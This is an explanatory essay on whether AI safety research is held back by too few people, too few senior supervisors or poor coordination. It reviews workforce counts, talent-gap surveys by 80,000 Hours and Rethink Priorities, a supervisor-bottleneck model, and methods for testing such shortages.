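# Does a shortage of people or of coordination limit AI safety? How to assess it

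## The field, its kinds of work and the claim that it lacks people

AI safety is work meant to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harm could be accidental, if engineers build a capable system that pursues goals they did not intend, or deliberate, if a government or criminal group uses a capable system to harm others. A handful of researchers took up the problem around 2000. The field has grown considerably since then but is still small compared with the AI industry, and people who work in it often say it is short of people. That claim is harder to assess than it sounds because it covers several different complaints.

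### The work and the employers

Outsiders usually think of AI safety as technical research. Researchers train AI models, study their inner workings to learn why they behave as they do, and test methods for keeping them honest and under human control. Some of this work is conceptual, closer to mathematics or philosophy than to programming. In the related field of evaluation, testers measure what a model can do, such as write working malware, and whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. Security specialists protect the models from theft.

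Policy and governance work is more mixed, covering legal research, lobbying, compliance and the writing of AI companies' internal rules. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of posts and documents about hiring, many of these jobs must be done in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. The review's author works in field-building (bringing people and money into the field and matching them to projects) and so has a professional interest in the subject.

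Organisations also need people to run them. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruiting and events. Employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but they want research programme managers who already know it. People who do this kind of work rather than research are called generalists. Grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation funds, number only a few dozen worldwide by the same review's estimate.

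In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) found 277 technical researchers and listed them by employer. Of these, 55 worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models). Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had about ten each. The largest university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had 25. The largest category, with 80 people, was "other", which covered independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes. The table includes no government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from 2023, and it and its American counterpart are now an established part of the field.

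### The usual way in

A software engineer who decides to move into AI safety probably begins with a part-time course, such as one run by the training organisation BlueDot, where she reads the main arguments and discusses them with other beginners. If she wants to do technical research, she may then try ARENA, a bootcamp in London that teaches the engineering skills in four to five weeks and pays for travel, lodging and meals. Applicants are expected to know Python and some basic mathematics.

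The next step is a fellowship, a paid placement of weeks to months, usually under a mentor. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, describes MATS as the largest and best-known technical fellowship. MATS lasts 12 weeks, pays $1,250 a week plus $2,000 a week for computing, and offers some fellows a further 6 to 12 months. The selective programmes admit only a few percent of applicants. A fellow who does well leaves with a paper or project and a mentor who can recommend her.

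With luck, that leads to a junior post at a lab, nonprofit or institute, where she works on a question someone else has chosen. A senior researcher chooses the questions, works without supervision and supervises others. Few programmes help junior researchers become senior ones. The MATS Residency comes close to doing this. Up to 30 people a year pursue their own research plans there for 6 to 24 months, on salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

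Generalists have no such path. Fellowships mostly select for research skill, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that personal connections are a generalist's most promising way to a first job. Its author entered the field by organising an effective altruism group and then winning a place on one of the few fellowship tracks for field-builders.

### Where "400 people" came from

The figure most often cited with the claim that AI safety lacks people is 400, which has two origins. One is a count McAleese made in September 2022, using staff pages, information from employees, and the names of authors on publications and forum posts. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time counted as one. He estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, with a range of 140 to 761 for the total, and rounded these figures to 300 technical, 100 non-technical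 and 400 overall.

Readers criticized the table in the comments. One argued that the non-technical figure should be nearer 55, because several of the institutes on the list mostly study other things. Another noticed that authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, were counted again under their employers. McAleese corrected many rows and rebuilt the "other" category by hand.

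Four months later Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also arrived at 400. Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, and his estimate replaced its earlier figure of 300. He combined three estimates, one based on staff listings in the public database AI Watch, one adapted from an older estimate by Gavin Leech, and one adapted from McAleese's table. Their averages were 196, 580 and 267 people for technical work, and 151, 100 and 81 for governance. Hilton took the geometric mean of each set (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together), which gives about 310 people for technical work and 107 for governance.

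The two figures of 400 do not confirm each other, because one was used to produce the other. The underlying data was also rough. Rice writes in *AI Watch* that a listing there is mostly a sociological indication that someone belongs to these circles. Hilton reported spending about two days on his estimate and gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He also guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles, which the figure of 400 excludes.

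The number has been repeated without its caveats. Episode notes for the 80,000 Hours podcast give the older figure, "around 300 people worldwide", with no range. By about early 2024, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, Vaipan, was asking whether anyone had updated the estimate, given the many new organisations. The figure of 400 describes 2022 and is now out of date. McAleese has since put the total at 1,100 for 2025, and a later 80,000 Hours profile, quoted on the web page *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, gives "a few thousand".

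There is little sign that a careers adviser's incentive to report a low count, which makes a newcomer seem able to add more, biased the estimate. Hilton's revision raised the number, and he noted that the increase reflected better counting rather than growth.

### The talent-gap debate

The claim that AI safety lacks people took shape in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how people can do the most good with their money or careers. Many people came to AI safety through EA. Its best-known early advice was to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought the emphasis on earning to give had gone too far. He argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that many causes would gain much more from one extra suitable worker than from a donation the size of that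 worker's salary.

The entry *Talent vs. funding constraints* on the EA Forum illustrates the idea with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million and turns away good people who contact it because it cannot pay them.

Todd likened AI safety to the first organisation. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had added the $1 million it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to fund safety research, but he thought there were too few capable people to pay. He argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. He also expected donations to grow faster than the supply of people able to use them.

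80,000 Hours then put the question to employers, starting with a 2016 survey of 16 organisations, reported in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). In the next year's survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders rated how "talent constrained" their organisations were at 2.5 out of 4, and how "funding constrained" at 1.2. They thought doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more good, and doubling their money 28% more. The median respondent would have wanted $250,000 to go without a recent junior hire for three years, and $1 million to go without a senior one. In *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the talent rating was 2.8 and the funding rating 1.5.

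These surveys are weaker evidence about AI safety than their later reputation suggests. The 2018 survey had 37 respondents, including staff of animal and global-poverty charities, three people from 80,000 Hours itself, and one each from OpenAI and DeepMind. Respondents most often said their own organisations would need operations and management, with 20 mentions each; expertise in machine learning and AI came fourth, with 11. 80,000 Hours warned that many answers were probably gut reactions. The survey page also served as a recruiting notice, inviting readers to get in touch about jobs at the organisations surveyed.

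Meanwhile, applicants had believed the reports of a shortage. In February 2019 a pseudonymous writer reported in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that they had made 20 applications, received no offers, and spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on the applications alone. The writer had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Few of the jobs were in AI safety itself, but they were at the kind of organisation that had reported the shortage. A second applicant replied that they had spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018 and had ended up with a place at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

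About a week later, Muehlhauser (2019) explained in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* how Open Philanthropy had hired five people from a round in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its mission. Twelve came for a three-month paid trial. In most cases the foundation could not tell who would suit the work until about two months in. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples or proper training materials to give the trialists. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but the foundation's ability to assess and deploy it was weak. This account is especially telling because it comes from an employer that had money and applicants but still could not take on many people.

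80,000 Hours had by then started to retreat. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), it accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It now argued that fields lack specific skills, and that the rarer the skill, the lower an ordinary applicant's chance of being hired. If a typical hiring round accepts 1–10% of applicants, an organisation willing to accept three times that share still rejects at least 70%. Attracting people with higher pay is expensive, because an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh spends about twice the old salary on the extra hire.

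Disappointment persisted after the correction. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay on EA careers, called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase and said that able graduates had ended up without EA jobs and disillusioned. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, an outsider's check, reported that organisations generally seemed to hire as many people as they set out to, though it left out posts such as director of operations for lack of evidence. According to the anecdotal account in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many generalist openings in AI safety still draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

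### Four claims under one phrase

Both camps could be right because they were talking about different things. "The field is short of people" can mean any of four claims, and each could be true without the others.

| Claim | A field where only this is true | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few people work on the problem | Four hundred well-led people fill every post and divide the work sensibly, but the problem needs thousands | More posts, hence more money and more organisations |
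| Posts are hard to fill | A large, well-run field needs a rare skill, such as machine-learning expertise combined with experience of government | Training or recruiting for that skill |
| People in the field lack guidance | Junior researchers are plentiful and fill every post, but nobody has created posts for supervisors | Research managers and time from senior staff |
| Efforts are badly divided | Plenty of well-supervised teams unknowingly run the same experiment while other questions go untouched | Shared plans, and referral of good candidates between organisations |

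A head count is relevant only to the first row, and even there it needs a standard of comparison. One reader of Hilton's post objected that it didn't indicate whether the right number was 500 or 500,000. Muehlhauser's account belongs mostly in the third row, although people often cite rounds like his as proof of the second.

In practice, one kind of shortage can also cause another. Where senior researchers are scarce, employers turn down juniors who would need supervision and leave posts unfilled despite having many applicants. Hiring managers told MATS roughly this, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. 80,000 Hours listed coordination and management as bottlenecks separate from funding, and noted that several organisations in its 2018 survey reported being short of neither money nor skills.

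A funder who thinks the field simply needs more people will pay for more fellowship places. If the field lacks supervisors, those places will leave more fellows competing for their time, and the same money would do more as salaries for research managers. The director of a training programme similarly chooses between enlarging the next cohort and recruiting a different kind of person. The 2026 review favours recruiting a different kind of person. Its author thinks new programmes would still be worth having if they aim at more senior people or at particular unfilled roles.

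Misjudging whether the field lacks people has personal consequences for someone considering a change of career. The applicant of 2019 wrote that, had they known how competitive the jobs were, they would have chosen applications more carefully and looked sooner at other ways to have a useful career. Even where a real shortage exists, 80,000 Hours now advises people to test their fit without a large commitment, keep a good backup plan and probably not quit their jobs.

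## How to test whether a shortage limits progress

To say that a shortage of people limits AI safety is to predict that the field would achieve noticeably more with a few more of them. Economists set out predictions of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A rough one for AI safety is:

progress = f(juniors, seniors, money, compute, access, time)

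Compute is the processing power that experiments run on, and access is permission to study AI companies' unreleased models or internal data. Time is included because safety research is much less useful if it arrives after a dangerous system. Nobody knows the shape of f, but anyone who claims a shortage can use the formula to specify which input they would increase and what they would hold fixed.

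The marginal value of an input is the extra progress from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. The limiting input is the one with the highest marginal value relative to the money and other resources that one more unit requires. For example, an extra senior researcher who adds five times as much progress as an extra junior but costs ten times as much is the worse buy. Mentors' time also counts as a resource, since every new fellow takes up some of a mentor's week.

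Money is awkward to treat as a separate input because people mostly spend it on the other inputs. Another million dollars is worth as much as the best thing it can buy. If it would bring in five good researchers next month, the field lacks researchers because it lacks the money to pay them. If no amount of money would bring them in within five years, the field is short of people.

### The supervisor example

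Some inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one can stop production. A car factory that has run out of wheels gains nothing from more engines. Other inputs can partly replace each other. A team with little compute can design smaller experiments, and a team without access to a company's best model can study a public one. When inputs are substitutable in this way, several limit progress at once, each to some degree.

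Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 500 people who want junior posts. Suppose too that an unsupervised junior produces nothing useful and that there is plenty of money for salaries. The number of productive juniors is the smaller of two quantities, the juniors available and the places under a supervisor:

productive juniors = min(500, 3 × 100) = 300

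The other 200 juniors have no supervisor. Recruiting 50 more juniors would raise that number to 250 and leave the number of productive juniors at 300. Adding ten seniors instead would make 30 of the waiting juniors productive. Seniors remain the limiting input until there are 167 of them, enough to supervise all 500 juniors, after which juniors become the limiting input.

In this field, the average supervised junior contributes a great deal, but the next recruit would contribute nothing because seniors have no time to supervise anyone else. A training programme could therefore truthfully report that its graduates in supervised posts do excellent work, even though the field does not need more graduates. Confusing the average contribution with that of the next recruit is probably the most common mistake in arguments about shortages. The ratio of five juniors to each senior does not by itself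 show whether the field needs recruits. If each senior could supervise six people, the same ratio would leave seniors with time to spare, and the field would need recruits.

Real limits on supervision are less strict than this. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, an EA Forum page that draws on interviews with hiring managers and team leads, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. That describes a gradual decline. Some juniors also get useful work done alone. The table keeps the 100 seniors and 500 juniors but varies how much an unsupervised junior achieves, where a supervised junior's work counts as 1.

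| Work of an unsupervised junior | Gain from 50 more juniors | Gain from 10 more seniors | Juniors needed to match one senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 5 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

At 0.4, fifty more juniors add slightly more than ten more seniors do, although each senior still adds 4.5 times as much as each junior. The choice then depends on cost. If finding or training a senior costs more than 4.5 times as much as recruiting a junior, juniors are the limiting input, even though 200 of them already lack a supervisor. (The example also holds the number of seniors fixed, whereas in a real field some juniors become seniors.)

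### The dispute about the question

Some people in the field think it is a mistake to ask whether AI safety is "talent constrained" or "funding constrained". They point out that the word "constraint" suits a production line, where the slowest machine sets the pace and speeding up any other machine achieves nothing. In AI safety, more money and more people each get more work done. Calling the field talent constrained can therefore only mean that extra people would add more than extra money, and those who make this claim should say how much more. The sceptics also doubt that the difference could be large, because grantmakers regularly decide how much to spend on training and how much on research. If training were a much better use of money, competent grantmakers would shift spending towards it until the advantage disappeared.

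One reply is that the same mathematics covers both a production line and AI safety. In an optimisation problem, each constraint has a shadow price, which is how much output would rise if someone loosened that constraint slightly. On the production line, the shadow price is zero for every machine except the slowest. In AI safety, several constraints may have shadow prices above zero, with one far higher than the rest.

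The marginal values of different inputs can differ for years because the inputs adjust at different speeds. 80,000 Hours describes this happening after 2014, when large funders entered the fields it recommends. Demand for certain posts jumped, and the supply of qualified people could not catch up quickly. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours also says that finding, selecting and training one person can take over a year, and that the employer has to start again if the person doesn't fit.

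Hiring also happens in whole positions, since an organisation can't hire a fraction of a research director. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, a 2018 post by 80,000 Hours, describes organisations of under 30 people that can absorb only a few newcomers a year. Once their limited "hiring slots" are full, they turn away good applicants, however much money they have.

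The sceptics are right that anyone who claims there is a shortage must say how large it is. Their argument that it must be small is weaker, because it assumes that grantmakers know roughly what an extra hire and an extra dollar would achieve. When surveyed, leaders of organisations have given answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

An organisation can also be short of both money and people. 80,000 Hours imagines one with a simple plan that needs little management but many expensive staff with a rare skill. For cases where a comparison is still useful, 80,000 Hours has a narrower definition, which compares two things one person could do. An organisation is talent constrained if people able to do an important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by working elsewhere and donating.

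### Pay, and what leaders say a hire is worth

The simplest test is whether pay in the scarce occupation is rising faster than in comparable work, since employers who can't find enough people should offer more money. In the 1950s, amid talk of a shortage of scientists and engineers, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* whether a shortage existed and in what sense there could be one. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, modelled how that market adjusts. If demand keeps growing and employers raise pay only after a delay, posts can stay empty for years while pay is rising.

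In AI safety, pay is an unreliable sign of a shortage. A nonprofit may hold salaries down to be fair to existing staff or to reassure donors, so pay may not rise even when there is a shortage. Commercial AI companies compete for many of the same machine-learning researchers, and can push up their pay even when safety organisations need no more people than before. One commenter on the 2018 post suggested asking employers what their staff could earn elsewhere, which would help to distinguish a shortage of people from low pay.

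Because pay is such a poor measure of a hire's value, surveyors have asked leaders what sum they would trade for one. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money would just make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. The 2017 wording was similar. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* split the question into parts and put them to people at a meeting of organisations that build and fund the EA community.

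| Survey | What leaders put a price on | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 (median) | Three years of a recent hire | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 (median) | Three years of a recent hire | $450,000 | $3 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 (mean) | The first-choice applicant instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 (mean) | Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
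| Rethink Priorities, 2024 (mean) | A similar person joining the EA community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

The early figures are possible, though they startled readers. 80,000 Hours pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years.

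Even so, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the answers, and advised readers not to rely on them. Of the 27 people who answered about senior hires in 2018, nine named $10 million or more, and a tenth of them named $380,000 or less. 80,000 Hours called the results very similar to the previous year's, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. Some respondents answered quickly, and some had probably seen the previous year's results, which may have primed them to give high figures.

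The wording caused more trouble. The leaders were pricing somebody they had already found, trained and come to trust, so the sum included what it would take to do the same with a new recruit. An organisation that can easily raise money may also name a large sum for losing an employee, more because extra donations are of little use to it than because it values the employee highly.

Respondents could also easily forget to subtract the value of the manager's time. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would use $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer. A small difference in ability can therefore lead an employer to put a very high price on one hire and none on the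 next.

A commenter with recruiting experience went further and argued that if managers already divide their time well between hiring and other work, the last person they choose to hire must be worth about zero after subtracting the value of what the managers would otherwise have done. This applies the sceptics' argument about grantmakers within a single organisation. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that, by this accounting, every activity except the best one has a value of zero or less. They estimated that a month of senior staff time spent on recruiting would lower the estimated value of a junior hire by only about 14%, but the two did not reach agreement.

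Other errors can make leaders' estimates of a hire's value too low. Leaders may feel uncomfortable naming a large sum, or worry that it will put donors off. They may also overlook the chance that a junior employee will become a manager, or take what they have learned to another organisation.

Rethink Priorities asked about an ordinary hiring round, which avoided several of these faults. Its results suggest that replacement matters a great deal. For both junior and senior posts, an employer who lost its first choice would on average keep about two-thirds of the value of filling the post by hiring its second choice. For junior posts, the median value of the second choice was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of employing them.

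Rethink Priorities also asked the same leaders how large a one-year grant they would accept if they had to stop at the point where further spending became half as cost-effective as their current spending. The median answer was $5 million. So these organisations valued good staff highly but could still use much more money. However, only 25 people took part, they had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and some said the questions on hiring were too hard. Answers to those questions typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

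The 2017 question about doubling an organisation's money or its pool of applicants comes closer to measuring marginal value than the price of a past hire does. However, only 18 people answered it, and the unweighted averages, 36% for money and 48% for applicants, were closer together than the averages weighted by organisation size. Doubling is also a large change, and doubling a budget doesn't cost the same as doubling a pool of applicants.

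Unlike these surveys, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* was specifically about AI safety. Its author asked blog readers with experience of AI alignment, especially of grantmaking, to compare the value of various goods, and kept 50 of the 61 responses, mostly discarding those from people who had failed a comprehension question. The median respondent considered one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS as valuable as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The author rounded this to $100,000, which a commenter who appeared to work at MATS said was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort.

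Another commenter objected that those numbers, which make enlarging the programme look like a bargain, describe the average fellow rather than the last one admitted. The author had told respondents to picture a typical graduate, and the last person admitted is presumably weaker. Other people had also paid for the months of reading and courses that got the applicants that far. The first commenter replied that one more fellow sometimes lets the programme take on a mentor it would otherwise have turned away, and that a weaker fellow would probably be only slightly less valuable. Neither had data on the last people admitted. As the supervisor example shows, even a fellow as good as the rest adds little if nobody can supervise them afterwards.

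Almost everyone who gives evidence on this question has an interest in the answer. Training programmes grow if the field lacks people. Employers gain from a larger pool of applicants, and a rejected applicant has reason to blame a lack of funding. A published consensus may also be narrower than it sounds. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, attendees at a February 2026 summit broadly agreed that "talent, not funding" was the binding constraint on AI safety. That line summarises memos attendees wrote for the event. The questionnaire covered risk, timelines and which problems deserved more resources, and 59 attendees allowed the organisers to use their answers. One commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

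Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as Muehlhauser's admission that his foundation could not absorb the good applicants it had. Answers that explicitly separate people from money also deserve more weight. 80,000 Hours drafted a better question in which a genie offers an employer either a new applicant or a sum of money to distribute to any organisations it likes. The applicant is as far ahead of the next best as the employer's last hire had seemed. This wording would keep the employer from understating the value of money by considering only its own finances.

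### Queues, vacancies and idle capacity

Unemployed applicants and unfilled jobs are easier to observe than people's private valuations. Many applicants without jobs and no vacancies suggest a shortage of jobs, while vacancies that stay open at reasonable pay suggest a shortage of people. When a field has both unsuccessful applicants and lasting vacancies, as AI safety does, the most likely explanation is that the applicants lack the skills the jobs require.

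Employers can easily overestimate the number of applicants, because if 100 people each apply for 20 jobs, employers receive 2,000 applications. Advertised vacancies can also understate the need for staff, because an organisation with nobody to supervise a newcomer may never advertise. In the supervisor example, the 100 seniors might post no vacancies because each already has three juniors, and an observer would see only a surplus of applicants.

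The number of applicants who clear the hiring bar is better evidence of a shortage than the total number of applicants. A commenter on the 2018 post distinguished two kinds of role. For some, such as running a research group, organisations would hire everyone who clears a high bar. For others, there are more good candidates than places. Extra candidates who clear the bar would go straight to work in the first kind of role. In the second kind, they would mostly displace each other, though the person hired might be a little better.

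A post can also be hard to fill and yet not hold back the field. An organisation might search for a year for an events manager who speaks three languages, and its research would hardly suffer. Or it might fill an important post by recruiting from another safety organisation, which moves the shortage there. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 prefers to ask about particular organisations, because a reader who knows which employers need a skill can decide whether to learn it. That is sensible for someone choosing a career, but a funder also has to ask whether filling the post would benefit the field.

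Idle capacity is a more direct sign. If inputs work in fixed proportions, an unused input is not the limiting one, so an investigator can look for unspent grants, idle computers, unfilled fellowship places and supervisors with spare time. The 200 unsupervised juniors in the example are idle capacity, so adding more juniors would achieve nothing.

People sometimes keep capacity idle for good reasons, such as holding a reserve for a bad year. An unspent grant budget could equally mean that there are too few good projects or too few grantmakers to find them. Busy people can also mislead an investigator. Senior researchers who spend their days booking rooms and chasing invoices look fully occupied, but their organisation needs an operations manager rather than more researchers.

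### Changes in supply and selection cut-offs

A sudden outside change in the supply of money or people can show what that input adds. Examples include a new foundation opening, a government easing its visa rules, or a company closing a research team and releasing its staff. If progress then speeds up where the input increased, but not in similar places where it stayed the same, the input was probably limiting progress. The arrival of large funders after 2014 is a partial example. Filling certain posts became the main difficulty soon afterwards, which fits the idea that the limit had shifted from money to people. However, 80,000 Hours inferred this from its own view of the field, and did not measure what the money achieved or compare the field with one that received none.

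Changes rarely affect only one input. A new funder usually brings attention, which brings recruits, so several inputs rise at once. The effect may also take years to appear. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had noticed that some jobs that were hard to fill two years earlier were attracting more good candidates than employers could tell apart. An evaluator who stopped after the first year would have wrongly reported a lasting shortage.

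When there is no real change to study, people in the field sometimes imagine one. In one online debate, a participant asked what would happen if MATS suddenly grew tenfold, to a cohort of 1,000, or if two grantmaking funds grew tenfold. The participant expected little from the larger cohort and a great deal from the larger funds. Another participant agreed about the funds, especially if they also increased their capacity to make grants. Thought experiments like this are useful for finding out which other inputs someone is assuming, but they are not evidence about what would happen.

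Selection cut-offs offer a cleaner comparison than most outside events. If a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more, applicants with 81 and 79 are nearly identical, and luck may have decided who got in. An evaluator can compare the two groups' work three years later. If those with 81 have done much better work, the fellowship probably caused most of the difference. If the groups have done equally well, another place would have added little, perhaps because people just below the line found another way into the field. The method measures the value of an additional place, which a funder considering expanding the programme needs to know.

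Comparing applicants just above and just below a programme's cut-off doesn't measure the value of another applicant. In the supervisor example, the 300th junior has a supervisor and is productive, while the 301st has none and produces nothing. An evaluator would find an enormous effect at the cut-off and might recommend a recruitment drive, which would achieve nothing. Displacement causes a similar error. If an admitted fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to the rejected applicant, the evaluator records a large benefit to the fellow, even though the field has gained very little.

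This comparison is difficult in practice because only a few people in any one cohort fall close to the admission cutoff, so an evaluator would have to combine several cohorts or programmes. Some programmes also have no single cutoff. The MATS commenter said that mentors there choose fellows by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same ones, and that some fellows later did better work than staff had expected and others did worse. An evaluator could still compare each mentor's last choice with the first person that mentor turned down, if someone had kept the rankings.

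### Measuring progress itself

These last two tests both require a measure of progress, and the field has not agreed on one. The ultimate goal is to lower the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can observe that chance from one year to the next. Papers are the obvious substitute because they are easy to count.

Papers differ too much in value for a count of them to mean much. 80,000 Hours notes that some people who study productivity believe researchers' output varies 100-fold. A commenter on the AI grantmaking survey guessed that even among very able safety researchers, the difference in impact might exceed 10,000-fold. If either is roughly right, a programme that produced one important result could be worth more than another that produced fifty papers. A count also leaves out the work of a security engineer who prevents the theft of a model, an adviser who improves a draft law, and much of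 what research managers do. Researchers inside companies may be unable to publish their best findings. Once funders start to reward the number of papers, researchers also have a reason to split one finding across several.

A better test starts from what each kind of work is for. If researchers are developing ways to detect hidden flaws in AI models, testers could plant known flaws and record how often and how quickly each team finds them. Evaluators could also count the safety methods that independent teams have replicated and that frontier labs use when they train or release a model. For work that can't be tested in these ways, a panel could rate projects several years later without knowing who had funded or trained the researchers. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, labs may adopt whichever methods are cheapest, and panel members may favor the same fashionable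 ideas as the researchers they judge.

Policy is harder to measure. Respondents to the AI grantmaking survey valued an improvement of five percentage points in American AI policy at about $8.1 million in a good grantmaker's hands. One reader found that absurdly low for influence over the government with the most power to bind AI companies. Another thought that a few dozen good explanatory videos might achieve more than 5%, since the government's competence on the subject was close to zero, and that any clarification of the question would change the answer greatly. A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the results of advocacy come so slowly, and are so hard to trace, that experienced advocates often disagree about which of their own actions helped. An evaluator can record whether a bill's text changed or an agency hired technical staff, but has to rely on judgment to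 estimate how much safer that made anyone.

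## Counting the people who work on AI safety and those who could

Counts of the AI safety workforce published since 2025 range from about 1,100 full-time equivalents to nearly 10,000 research paper authors. They use different definitions of AI safety and different records: lists of organisations, employees' online profiles, and the proceedings of academic conferences. Each kind of record leaves out people who appear in another.

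### Organisations and their staff

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) updated the count of 400 he had made three years earlier. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 to 49 non-technical ones (his table and summary differ slightly), and estimated that the technical organisations had about 600 FTEs and the non-technical ones about 500. More than half of the technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer. The largest employer on the two lists is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff, followed by the European AI Office, with 50 non-technical staff.

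McAleese estimated the size of each organisation by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and what it had produced, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. He published no rule for deciding which work counts as AI safety. His technical list includes the training programme MATS, and his non-technical list includes institutes that study many other effects of AI.

Readers who knew particular organisations soon found errors, mostly undercounts. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical staff working on safety, but one reader put its safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised at how low the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were. McAleese replied that he had inferred them partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work on safety full-time. He accepted that the labs might have many other people who sometimes work on it. A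 researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the table. The same researcher thought the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety work without calling it that.

A few errors made the count too high. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, until a reader pointed it out. The corrected table has one entry of 30. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there work on the governance of very advanced AI, and expected the same to be true of other institutes with a broad remit.

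McAleese also used the lists to estimate growth, but these estimates are less reliable because he assumed that every organisation had had its present staff since it was founded. DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the totals from 2010, the year the company was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese's curve shows about 50 for that year, and he agreed that this was too high.

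Inflated early numbers make later growth look slower than it was. McAleese fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew 21% a year and technical organisations 24%. If the field had 50 people in 2015, growth to the 604 he counted in 2025 averaged 28% a year, or 35% if it had 30.

His growth rate for non-technical staff, about 30% a year, is harder to interpret because he fitted a straight line. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. As another sign of growth in governance work, he found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Scholars choose these tags themselves, so some of the increase may come from people who were already doing the work and later added the tag.

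Another reader used McAleese's revisions to argue that he was still missing people. His 2022 data implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 data implied more than 100 for that year. If he finds some researchers only after they have worked in the field for years, he has presumably missed others who work in it now. Projecting the past revisions forward, the reader suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the technical workforce at 900 to 1,200.

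The reader's argument is reasonable, but the number is unreliable. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. He later used the current size for every year, which would have raised his figures for 2016 even if he had found nobody new. He also added organisations, which does support the reader's argument. An undercount seems likely, given these additions and what people inside the organisations reported, but nobody has measured how large it is.

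### Employee profiles at the labs

The labs could clear up part of this by publishing their own numbers, but they declined to give any to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist. For her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), she turned to Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to the full text reprinted in Mint.

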